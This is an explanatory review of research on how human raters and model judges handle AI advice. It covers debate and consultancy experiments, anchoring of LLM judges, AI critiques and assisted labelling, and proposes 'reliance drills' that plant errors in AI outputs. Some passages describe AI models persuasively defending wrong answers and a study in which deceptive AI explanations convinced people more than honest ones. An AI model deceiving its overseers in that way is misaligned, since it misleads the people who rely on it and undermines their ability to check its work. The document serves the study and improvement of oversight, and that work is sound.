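The guidance did not help. Freelancers who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's wrong answers, but the group with guidance moved less towards its right ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested checks likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have worked. The guidance did significant harm among the first 67 participants and none among the last 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop their research early. The researchers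 changed the pay and the instructions together, so it is unclear which change mattered, if either did.

More worryingly, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. This happened even among participants who earned a bonus for being right. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have counted each one they verified as support for the conclusion.

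Another possible explanation is that some questions were misleading, so that anyone who researched them online would tend to reach the same wrong answer as GPT-4. To test this, an experimenter would need to compare these freelancers with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

The study did include ten people who worked without AI help, although the researchers recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more:

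| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and guidance | 73% | 6 points |

Two of the ten unassisted people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. Another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. If GPT-4's answers had made no difference and the groups had been alike, the chance that the two best scores would both come from the unassisted ten would have been less than 1%. The AI's answers may have helped weak researchers while holding back strong ones. This is tentative, because the unassisted group was so small and people weren't randomly assigned, but if true it would matter for any organisation that chooses its reviewers for their skill.

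The 106 freelancers had about 1,700 hours in total for research, yet they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to the simple forms of help they tested and provide little evidence about the prospects of AI oversight in general. For example, they did not test a debate with several rounds.

### When the judge is a language model

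Developers also use language models to judge other models' work, and these judges can follow wrong advice too. In Khan and colleagues' assigned consultancies, model judges scored 54%, compared with 78% for people, so the model judges accepted wrong answers nearly as often as right ones.

Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The consultant was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. To study open consultancy, the researchers reused the assigned consultancies in which the model happened to be defending the answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was right on 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task.

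The AI consultant convinced the judges about equally often whether the answer it chose was right or wrong. Judges were also less accurate when the consultant defended its own wrong answers than when it defended wrong answers assigned at random. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Experiments that assign wrong answers at random may therefore overstate how well judges catch an AI's own mistakes.

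When an opponent argued the other side, the judges caught many more of the model's own errors but accepted fewer of its right answers. Because the model was usually right, their overall accuracy was often no better than in open consultancy, and sometimes worse. An opponent is therefore most useful when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Debate did not reliably improve on having no advice either. It helped most judges when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, judges weaker than the debaters did about as well answering on their own. Carro and colleagues found similarly mixed results with newer models. Judging debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not significantly.

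Wrong advice to a model judge can be a single number. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a score for an earlier attempt. The researchers had drawn this score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

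Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the planted advice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which lowered their acceptance rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed. Averaged over the models, the effect was smallest for code reviews, at 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

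In a closer look at two of the models, adding a low planted score changed their ratings noticeably, but how low it was seemed to matter comparatively little. This pattern was clearest for GPT-4.1. Weight of advice would therefore describe this behaviour poorly. The models may have treated any earlier score below 4 as a sign that the text had already failed once.

Telling the judge that the text was a revision may have caused some of the drop. The researchers tested this separately and generally found a smaller effect, but they cannot isolate the effect of the score because the full prompt also added an attempt number. All the planted scores were low, so the experiment does not show whether a falsely high score would make a judge too generous, which is the error to worry about when the judge is supposed to stop bad work.

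The researchers also planted wrong labels in a classification task from industry, where people had supplied the correct ones. The models changed 10.2% of their correct judgments to match the planted label. On one scoring task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit instruction to disregard the earlier evaluation reduced its effect on the scores. Developers who want an independent second judgment would do better to leave the first one out of the prompt.

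## How raters respond to wrong labels, explanations and critiques

An AI that checks facts for human raters finds sources, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. A developer can choose which of these to show raters. Jain and colleagues tested which ones help raters when the AI is right and which mislead them when it is wrong.

### Showing raters more or less of the AI's work

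The raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate, and could search the web. The AI assistant, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

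The researchers planted no errors. They sorted the sentences afterwards by whether the AI's verdict matched an answer key from trained fact-checkers.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the raters. The researchers therefore planned to accept its verdicts when its confidence was above 62% and send people only the other 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time. This plan leaves about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes unchecked, which is over half.

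Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the uncertain sentences. One group worked without AI help and the other nine each saw a different display, with warnings that the information could be misleading. The next table shows three of the ten groups' accuracy on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
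| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. One of the paper's captions gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% is consistent with the split between right and wrong verdicts.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts had the largest gains in accuracy when it was right and the largest losses when it was wrong. Wrong verdicts led them to miss about 27% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, slightly less than in most of the problem-solving experiments. The warnings and the chance to search the web may have reduced the losses.

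The evidence-only display seems to have helped raters tell correct AI verdicts from wrong ones, while the fuller display mainly made them more likely to agree with the AI. If every rating that matches the AI's verdict counts as acceptance, d′, which measures discrimination, was about 0.85 without AI help, 0.95 with the fuller display and 1.18 with evidence alone. The criterion, which is lower when raters lean more towards acceptance, was −0.14 without help, −0.60 with the fuller display and −0.23 with evidence alone.

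The accuracy gain from showing evidence alone could be due to chance. It was the only one of the nine displays that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and even if none of the displays had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value that low. Evidence alone was also not significantly better overall than the fuller display in the table.

The experiment also cannot rule out that evidence alone does some harm when the AI is wrong. If the estimate for evidence alone was about as precise as those the researchers report for other displays, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten.

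Jain and colleagues conclude that raters overrely on the AI when they see its overall verdict with its reasoning or confidence score, but not when they see the verdict alone. The data do not support such a sharp distinction. When the AI was wrong, showing the verdict with a confidence score lowered the log-odds of a right answer by 0.36, which was just statistically significant. Among the displays that showed no significant harm, the largest drop was 0.34.

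Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. Seeing both didn't significantly help raters when the AI's own verdict was right or significantly hurt them when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that some raters may have ignored the long text.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If raters kept responding as they do in the table, they would be more accurate with reasoning and verdicts than with evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, raters with that display would be less accurate than the AI itself, so they would do better to accept every verdict.

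### Sound evidence behind a wrong verdict

Jain and colleagues point out a limitation in how they measured overreliance. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but a wrong verdict may come with sound evidence. In one of their examples, the AI checks the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It quotes one source for adults' daily requirement, 40 mg, and another for the amount in 100 grams of strawberries, 58.8 mg. Suppose it had quoted both figures correctly but concluded that the claim was false. Raters who saw only the quotations would have correct evidence for the right answer, while raters who saw everything would also have to resist a wrong verdict.

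The 64.0% in the table therefore doesn't measure how well people resist misleading evidence, since some of these raters may have seen nothing wrong. The software also guaranteed that every quotation appeared on the web page, so the AI could not invent a source. It could still choose a poor one or leave out the passage that mattered, as the human consultants who misled judges did.

To measure reliance on wrong evidence, an experimenter would have to check the quotations as well as the verdict, or plant misleading quotations. For example, one group could see a fair selection of quotations about a sentence, and another could see the same selection without the decisive quotation.

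### Pay and practice

Jain and colleagues also tested whether a bonus would make raters more careful. Raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned double their hourly pay. Among unassisted raters, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, which were also harder for people. But the bonus did not stop the AI's wrong answers from misleading raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts. Under the researchers' model, these raters were right only about 40% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 67% for unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

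With the bonus, evidence alone no longer raised accuracy significantly (72.4% compared with 68.9%). The assisted bonus groups worked a week later than the unassisted one, so timing may also have affected the comparison.

In a later round, many raters had practised on this task and similar ones, and unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Showing raters evidence alone now made no detectable difference to their accuracy, and the fullest display, which included a confidence score, lowered it to 70.0%. Replacing a random 30% of the raters' unassisted answers with the AI's would have lowered accuracy by about as much.

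An AI that is right only 60% of the time can reduce accuracy more for better raters than for beginners, which may explain why the same kind of display did not harm beginners overall. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to practise, so those who kept returning may have been more able or more motivated from the start. Some also took part in several of the later experiments.

A display that suits new raters may have to change as they improve. A developer who tested the assistant once, on beginners, would have missed the harm it did later.

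Another possible advantage of showing raters only the evidence is that their mistakes can still differ. In an additional experiment with 264 people, individual ratings on the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about six raters was right 84.5% of the time. The vote could not have helped so much if everyone had made the same mistakes. In the later round with practised raters, the researchers' figures imply that a majority vote of three or four raters added about four percentage points to accuracy on these sentences when raters saw only the evidence, but nothing when they saw the fullest display. Seeing the AI's verdicts may therefore have led raters to make the same mistakes.

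The follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried another way of hiding some of the AI's work. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks and answered them, and people gave their own answers to the subtasks on which it had low confidence. The model then combined the answers into a final one. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions, but not at all on the three sets that asked whether an AI or a person was being deceptive. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered the topic of the conversation instead of whether anyone was being deceptive. If so, the AI chose the wrong subtasks, and people could have answered them all correctly and still missed the deception.

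Wrong recommendations do less harm overall when an AI is better than the people it assists. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements for default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. The AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement. People who had its help followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

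### When assisted labels become the answer key

Raters' labels often serve as the answer key for testing a model. If the model has influenced those labels, its score will rise even if it has not improved. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how large this effect can be.

In one study, 410 crowdworkers were recruited to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the conversations were about COVID-19 in New York, and workers chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "family and friends" (as a reason for getting vaccinated). Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers had no help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, presented as a list of "suggested tags", as a list marked as coming from AI, or as choices already highlighted.

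Without suggestions, the majority of workers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on the display. By the acceptance formula that Berger and colleagues used, the suggestions led the majority to accept roughly 70% to 80% of the labels it would otherwise have rejected. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted.

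The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that the workers also chose with the share of the workers' labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons.

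The suggestions would also change a researcher's conclusions about the community. Unassisted workers found only four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19. The assisted labels would make this motive look nearly five times as common.

None of this proves that the workers overrelied on the AI. The experiment had no planted errors and no answer key apart from the workers' own judgments. The task was subjective, and unassisted workers often disagreed with one another. Workers had 20 labels to consider, so the suggestions may have reminded them of applicable labels they had overlooked. Planting a few labels that clearly do not fit an excerpt would help separate useful reminders from uncritical acceptance.

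Whichever explanation is right, the assisted labels can't be an independent test of the model that suggested them, and they may not be one for other models either. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better than they matched the unassisted workers' (F1 of 0.62 versus 0.47), so labels influenced by one model could also raise another's score. A developer who wants to use assisted labels could have a separate group label a random sample without help and score models only on that sample.

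Common warning signs would not have revealed the suggestions' influence. Workers took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt when GPT-4 supplied the labels, compared with 54 seconds without help, although part of the extra time went on a question about whether the suggestions were useful. They failed the basic comprehension checks about as often as unassisted workers and felt more confident in their answers. They also agreed with each other more, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable labels. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts, or people who know the community, might have been less influenced.

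### Critiques that help raters find flaws

A critique can influence a rater more subtly than a label because it directs attention to one part of the work. The best-known experiments with AI critiques are OpenAI's from 2022 and 2024. Their success rates are a poor guide to current systems because the models they used are now obsolete, but their designs show which questions researchers have and haven't tested.

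In the 2022 experiment from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, assisted workers saw up to eight AI critiques of each summary and could adopt any of them with a click. The critiques raised the rate at which workers found flaws planted in misleading summaries from 27% to 45%. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have rejected a false critique, because errors were planted only in the summaries.

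The AI produced false critiques of its own. One summary used "principals" instead of "principles". Three of the AI's five critiques gave the right correction, but in the other two the AI suggested adding an "l" and adding an "a", respectively.

To check indirectly whether workers were passing on false critiques, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge every critique submitted. These writers considered 71% of the assisted workers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted workers. But assisted workers submitted more critiques, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The extra false alarms may waste only a little time for someone who fixes each reported flaw, but they also corrupt the training data if they lower the rating of a sound answer.

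Workers were harsher when they had critiques. They found fault with 78% of the AI-written summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody knew how many of these summaries were really flawed, so the lower ratings could mean that workers noticed more real problems, accepted more false ones, or both.

The researchers had first tried a task closer to ordinary training on human feedback, in which people compare answers. They used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the answer key. Critiques written by people significantly improved an individual's accuracy, but any improvement from AI critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped the task because it needed too much data.

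In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the researchers asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors who reviewed the code without help.

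McAleese and colleagues also had contractors rate whether each critique contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. CriticGPT's critiques contained far more of both than critiques written by people. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, the resulting critiques had more of these problems than people's but fewer than CriticGPT's. This comparison used code with naturally occurring bugs that someone had already found.

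This is some of the most direct evidence on how people handle an AI's own false criticism. The contractors often deleted the AI's comments, and their final critiques contained fewer spurious problems than the AI's but more than critiques by people who worked without it. The contractors therefore probably kept some of the false criticism. The ratings combine invented bugs with trivial complaints, so we can't tell how often a contractor accepted a plainly false claim.

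That missing number matters for another of their results. The researchers ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, they showed its critique to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to supposedly flawless answers only 6% of the time.

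McAleese and colleagues take this as confirmation that the critic found hundreds of real errors. It probably found many, but the people who confirmed them had just read an argument that the answer was wrong. Showing the same people false critiques of answers known to be correct would measure how often they accept them, which would help establish how much of the 24% to believe.

Measuring how often raters believe false criticism would also help developers decide how many problems a critic should report. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic that reports more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more bugs that don't exist. They could adjust this balance, but did not know which setting would produce the best human ratings. A critic should report every possible problem it detects if raters easily reject false criticism, but only high-confidence problems if they tend to believe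 it.

### How many experiments use false critiques

Searches of recent research found no experiment in which people rating an AI's outputs read critiques that the experimenters knew to be false. The searches were not exhaustive, so such experiments may exist, but they are rare. Cen and colleagues gave their corrupted critiques of video captions only to models.

Among the experiments on people reviewing work, Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos comes closest to testing wrong critiques, because most of the planted scores were too harsh and each score came with a written rationale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

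The experts rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. Given a random pair of one planted and one accurate score, their ratings would favour the accurate one about 77% of the time. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, which is better than the 0.43 that Berger and colleagues' averages imply for people's decisions to switch to an AI's answer. But the planted errors were large, and the researchers had screened out those that nobody could have caught. If the rationales still matched the original scores, they would have contradicted the planted ones and made the errors easier to notice. The researcher who set the answer key had also read the AI's commentary, which may have made the AI's unaltered scores look more accurate than they were.

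The Monash experiment on unfairly harsh grades is another near match, but it was about grades rather than written critiques, which give a reviewer reasons to check.

A much larger experiment used false written reasons, but about news headlines. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated how much they believed true and false headlines, saw an AI's verdict, and rated the headlines again. GPT-3 had written the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is false because...", including for true headlines, where the result was in effect a false critique of a sound item. Some people saw false verdicts alone and others saw them with explanations, which separated the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

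The headline experiment suggests that false reasons can do more harm than a false label, which fits Jain and colleagues' results with reasoning and verdicts. But readers of a headline have little to check an explanation against. A rater with the full text of a summary, or its source, can check a critique against the passage it refers to.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether people can judge critiques more easily than the work itself. They gave people multiple-choice questions that they found hard. Some answered alone, some saw two AI answers with full reasoning, and some also saw two AI critiques of those answers. The answers and critiques came from a smaller and a larger version of the Qwen model and contained only the models' own errors.

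| Questions and AI | Accuracy alone | With two AI answers | With two critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. The percentages are consistent with sets of 64 questions, so adding critiques produced only two, one and five more correct answers. Wen and colleagues report overall accuracy at each stage. To measure overreliance, they would also need to separate the cases in which both critiques were wrong from those in which at least one was right, because a person who sees two conflicting critiques has a reason to look more closely.

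Model judges seem particularly vulnerable to false criticism. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI agents that can gather evidence before judging other agents' work, giving them cues that suggested either a harsh or a lenient verdict. Harsh cues overturned correct verdicts more often than lenient cues did, and even a weak, hedged cue could overturn one. But cues also corrected some wrong verdicts, sometimes by prompting a decisive check that the judge had skipped. Hiding every earlier opinion from a judge would therefore remove some useful criticism as well as misleading criticism. It is unknown whether people show the same asymmetry, because Dong and colleagues' harsh and generous errors concerned different items.

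False critiques may be hardest to catch when raters read the critique instead of the work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI write the critique of a scientific paper and that people check it for errors and important omissions. In a small trial with one real paper, all four people who did this found it easier than ordinary reviewing, and only two of them chose to consult the paper. The trial had no planted errors, but a reviewer who reads only the critique has almost no way to notice a flaw that it leaves out.

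## Testing reviewers at work with planted errors

Published experiments can't show an organisation how well its own staff catch an AI's mistakes. Staff may know the material better than most research participants, but they are also busier and check the same AI every day. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting errors in the AI outputs that people handle in their ordinary work. They compare this exercise, called a reliance drill, to the fake scam emails that companies send to see which employees fall for them.

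### The reliance drill

Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem one would solve more effectively alone. The organisation has to decide what "effectively" means. If a quick, roughly right answer is worth more than a slow, exact one, accepting a small AI error may be sensible, so the planted error has to be larger than one a reviewer could sensibly accept.

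Their main example is an AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients. The drill has five steps:

1. The investigators choose the error. Accuracy matters more than speed here, and doctors are usually right, so any mistake that could harm a patient will do.
2. They assess the risk. Most of the emails aren't urgent, the software can block sending during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a reply can't wait.
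3. They run the drill. In perhaps one draft in a thousand, a hidden prompt makes the AI include a small medical error. They flag any doctor who tries to send it as potentially overreliant.
4. They look for harm, including doctors who now distrust the AI too much, and hold a debriefing.
5. They correct overreliance, starting with a warning and moving to training if the problem persists or is widespread.

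A flag alone doesn't show overreliance as the paper defines it, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without the AI. Hunter and colleagues assume that doctors are accurate enough to make this unlikely. A hospital could test this assumption by asking some doctors to answer the same patients without a draft.

Hunter and colleagues worry that drills may make staff anxious about being tricked, or lead them to switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They also worry that a drill may coincide with an emergency. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, the researchers would allow drills only in a separate training environment, which is safer but less realistic.

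The paper outlines a trial but reports no results from a drill. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback on those errors. Comparing the two AI groups on the remaining questions would show whether the feedback made students more careful or only more suspicious.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published results from such a trial or from a workplace reliance drill, although companies may have run drills privately. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has suggested something similar in *Human review*, which lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that people's review of AI decisions is meaningful.

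### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have tested staff with planted items for about 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator would soon add fictional guns and other threats to the X-ray images inspected at airport checkpoints.

The technique, threat image projection, is now common. Software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife, typically into the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted it. If it did, the screener checks the scan again without the fake image, because the bag may also contain a real threat.

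Threat image projection tests how well screeners find threats without any AI advice, so it doesn't measure reliance. But research on it provides good evidence on whether tests with items planted at work measure real performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

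Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. In the researchers' model, a screener who scored one standard deviation higher on inserted threats would have found it about 85% of the time, so the scores modestly predicted performance with real objects. Screeners also caught a larger share of the inserted threats than of the real ones, so an organisation shouldn't assume that reviewers who catch 90% of planted errors also catch 90% of the AI's own errors.

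The airport's data had no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100%. At an airport, the resulting queue would soon have revealed the problem, but a reviewer who rejects too much correct AI advice is harder to notice. A reliance drill therefore has to score how reviewers respond to correct advice as well as to planted errors.

### Known-answer items in annotation

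Companies that pay crowdworkers to label data often mix in items whose answers they already know, called gold questions. If 25 of a worker's 500 images are gold questions, the company can estimate the worker's accuracy without checking the other 475. When workers check labels suggested by an AI, gold questions with wrong suggestions also measure how much the workers rely on the AI.

In slides on managing crowdworkers, Ipeirotis (2011) scores them with the formula

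quality = 1 − (expected cost of the worker's errors / expected cost of a spammer's errors).

A spammer here is someone whose labels are unrelated to the right answer. A perfect worker scores 1 and a spammer scores 0. The score can also penalize approving a bad item more than rejecting a good one.

Ipeirotis argues against a simple pass mark because it gives good workers no reason to do better than the mark and makes the company lose people who fall just below it but whose labels are still useful. He would instead pay workers according to the quality of their work.

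Gold questions can also improve people's work if they see how they did on them. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested this "visible gold" on workers who drew boxes around objects in images. The best version made the boxes 7% more accurate than the baseline. The workers had no AI advice, so it is unclear whether visible gold would reduce overreliance.

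### Keeping the test secret and harmless

Secrecy matters because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised test samples than on announced ones. The sensible compromise is to tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when.

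Hundl and colleagues describe a laboratory in Houston where a quality team, separate from the analysts, invents cases and submits them as if they came from the police. The officers whose names appear on the requests know about the tests, so they won't reveal them if an analyst calls with a question. In an AI drill, someone outside the review team should likewise know which items contain planted errors and be able to stop the drill.

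The laboratory also keeps its fake evidence out of real investigations. It registers volunteers' fingerprints under false names in a local database and uses only types of crime for which analysts don't search the state and national databases.

For AI outputs, the safest method is to block every item with a planted error from leaving the system, whether or not the reviewer catches it. The reviewer should then check the original version, as airport screeners do, because the AI may have made a mistake of its own. If the organisation uses the reviewers' judgments to train a model, it also has to remove the judgments on planted errors first.

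### How often to test

The next table shows how long it would take one reviewer, checking 50 items a day, to see 10 or 100 planted errors at rates from three of these programmes:

| Share of items that are tests | Source of the rate | Working days to reach 10 | Working days to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Hunter and colleagues' example | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2.9% | Buser and colleagues' airport | 7 | 69 |
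| 5% | Houston laboratory's target | 4 | 40 |

If one item in a thousand is a planted error, the drills take little of reviewers' time and barely change the AI's apparent accuracy, but a reviewer would need about eight years to see 100 planted errors. At 5%, the organisation learns much more, but its reviewers spend a twentieth of their time on tests.

An organisation that only wants to know how well its review process works can pool results across reviewers. If 50 reviewers each see ten planted errors and together catch 400 of the 500, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 83%. The true interval is somewhat wider because the 500 answers are not independent.

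### Scoring one reviewer

Judging an individual takes far more data. Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives the interval for the reviewer's true catch rate as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (10) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 49% to 94%. The reviewer may be excellent or may miss half of all errors, so one drill can't certify anyone. If the same reviewer caught 80 of 100, the interval would be 71% to 87%.

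A pass mark of 8 out of 10 planted errors would misjudge many people. Someone who catches 80% of errors on average would fail 32% of the time, while someone who catches only 60% would pass 17% of the time. Flagging people after a single miss is even harsher. A doctor who catches 90% of planted errors has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten, so a single miss should lead only to a reminder.

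Telling individual screeners apart by their scores takes many tests. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, took 93 to 189 inserted threats per screener, depending on the half-year. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324.

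By the same formula, ten inserted threats would have given a reliability of only 0.11 to 0.20, so at least 80% of the variation in scores would have been due to chance. Reviewers of AI outputs may differ from each other more than these screeners did, in which case fewer planted errors would be enough.

The number needed at the airport rose mainly because most screeners scored higher, which left smaller differences between them to measure. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

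Reviewers should also see errors of similar difficulty. In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts caught the largest planted errors nearly twice as often as the smallest, so a reviewer given the small errors would look much worse than an equally good colleague. Assigning errors at random evens out the difficulty only over many items.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality team had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Reviewers therefore need a way to challenge their scores.

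### What to tell reviewers afterwards

Giving feedback promptly lets reviewers see what they missed while they still remember the item. The feedback should include the correct answer and explain how they could have spotted the error, because telling reviewers only that they failed mostly encourages them to reject more advice. Reviewers should also be told when they reject correct advice.

Airport screeners get immediate feedback, but Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that no fictional threat is present may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. AI reviewers could make the same mistake if they learn to expect a message after every planted error. An organisation could reduce this risk by giving feedback at the end of the day, provided that it has already blocked the planted errors.

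### Distrust of good advice

Even with good feedback, drills may make reviewers reject advice they should accept. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 drafts. Before the drills, reviewers catch 10 of the errors and reject 1% of the 980 sound drafts. After the drills, they catch 14 errors but reject 5% of the sound drafts, about 39 more than before.

Their discernment (d′) has hardly changed, at 2.3 before and 2.2 after, so the drills have mainly made them warier. The added wariness is still worthwhile if letting an error through does more than about ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound draft. At airports, drills are partly meant to make screeners readier to suspect a threat, because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

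The rate of planted errors determines how much distrust is justified. If an AI is normally wrong 2% of the time, planting errors in 0.1% of items makes it look wrong 2.1% of the time, which is no reason to treat it differently. Planting errors in 5% of items makes it look wrong about 7% of the time. In that case, reviewers should know the AI's error rate without the planted errors, and the organisation should record how often they reject sound advice before and after the drills begin.

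### Learning to spot the tests

Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Houston's analysts recognised 51 of the 901 completed test cases as tests, including 31 of 284 drug cases. Some had handwriting too neat for a police officer, and one crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner correctly guessed that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it.

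The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for identifying a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. They have to explain how they recognized the test, and the quality team uses their answers to make later cases more realistic. Without the reward, the laboratory might never have learned about some of the 51.

At airports, some inserted threats look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 images with inserted threats, mixed with images of harmless bags. About one in six of the threat images had this alignment problem, which made the threat easier to find. But the researchers estimate that without the alignment problem, the share of inserted threats that screeners miss at work would rise only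 from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Planted AI errors may be easier to recognise than ones the AI makes on its own. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to give a false answer with a very short, convincing explanation, to show how a hidden prompt can produce wrong medical advice. Reviewers who are used to longer answers could learn to distrust the short ones. Changing one detail in an ordinary output would leave fewer clues that the error was planted.

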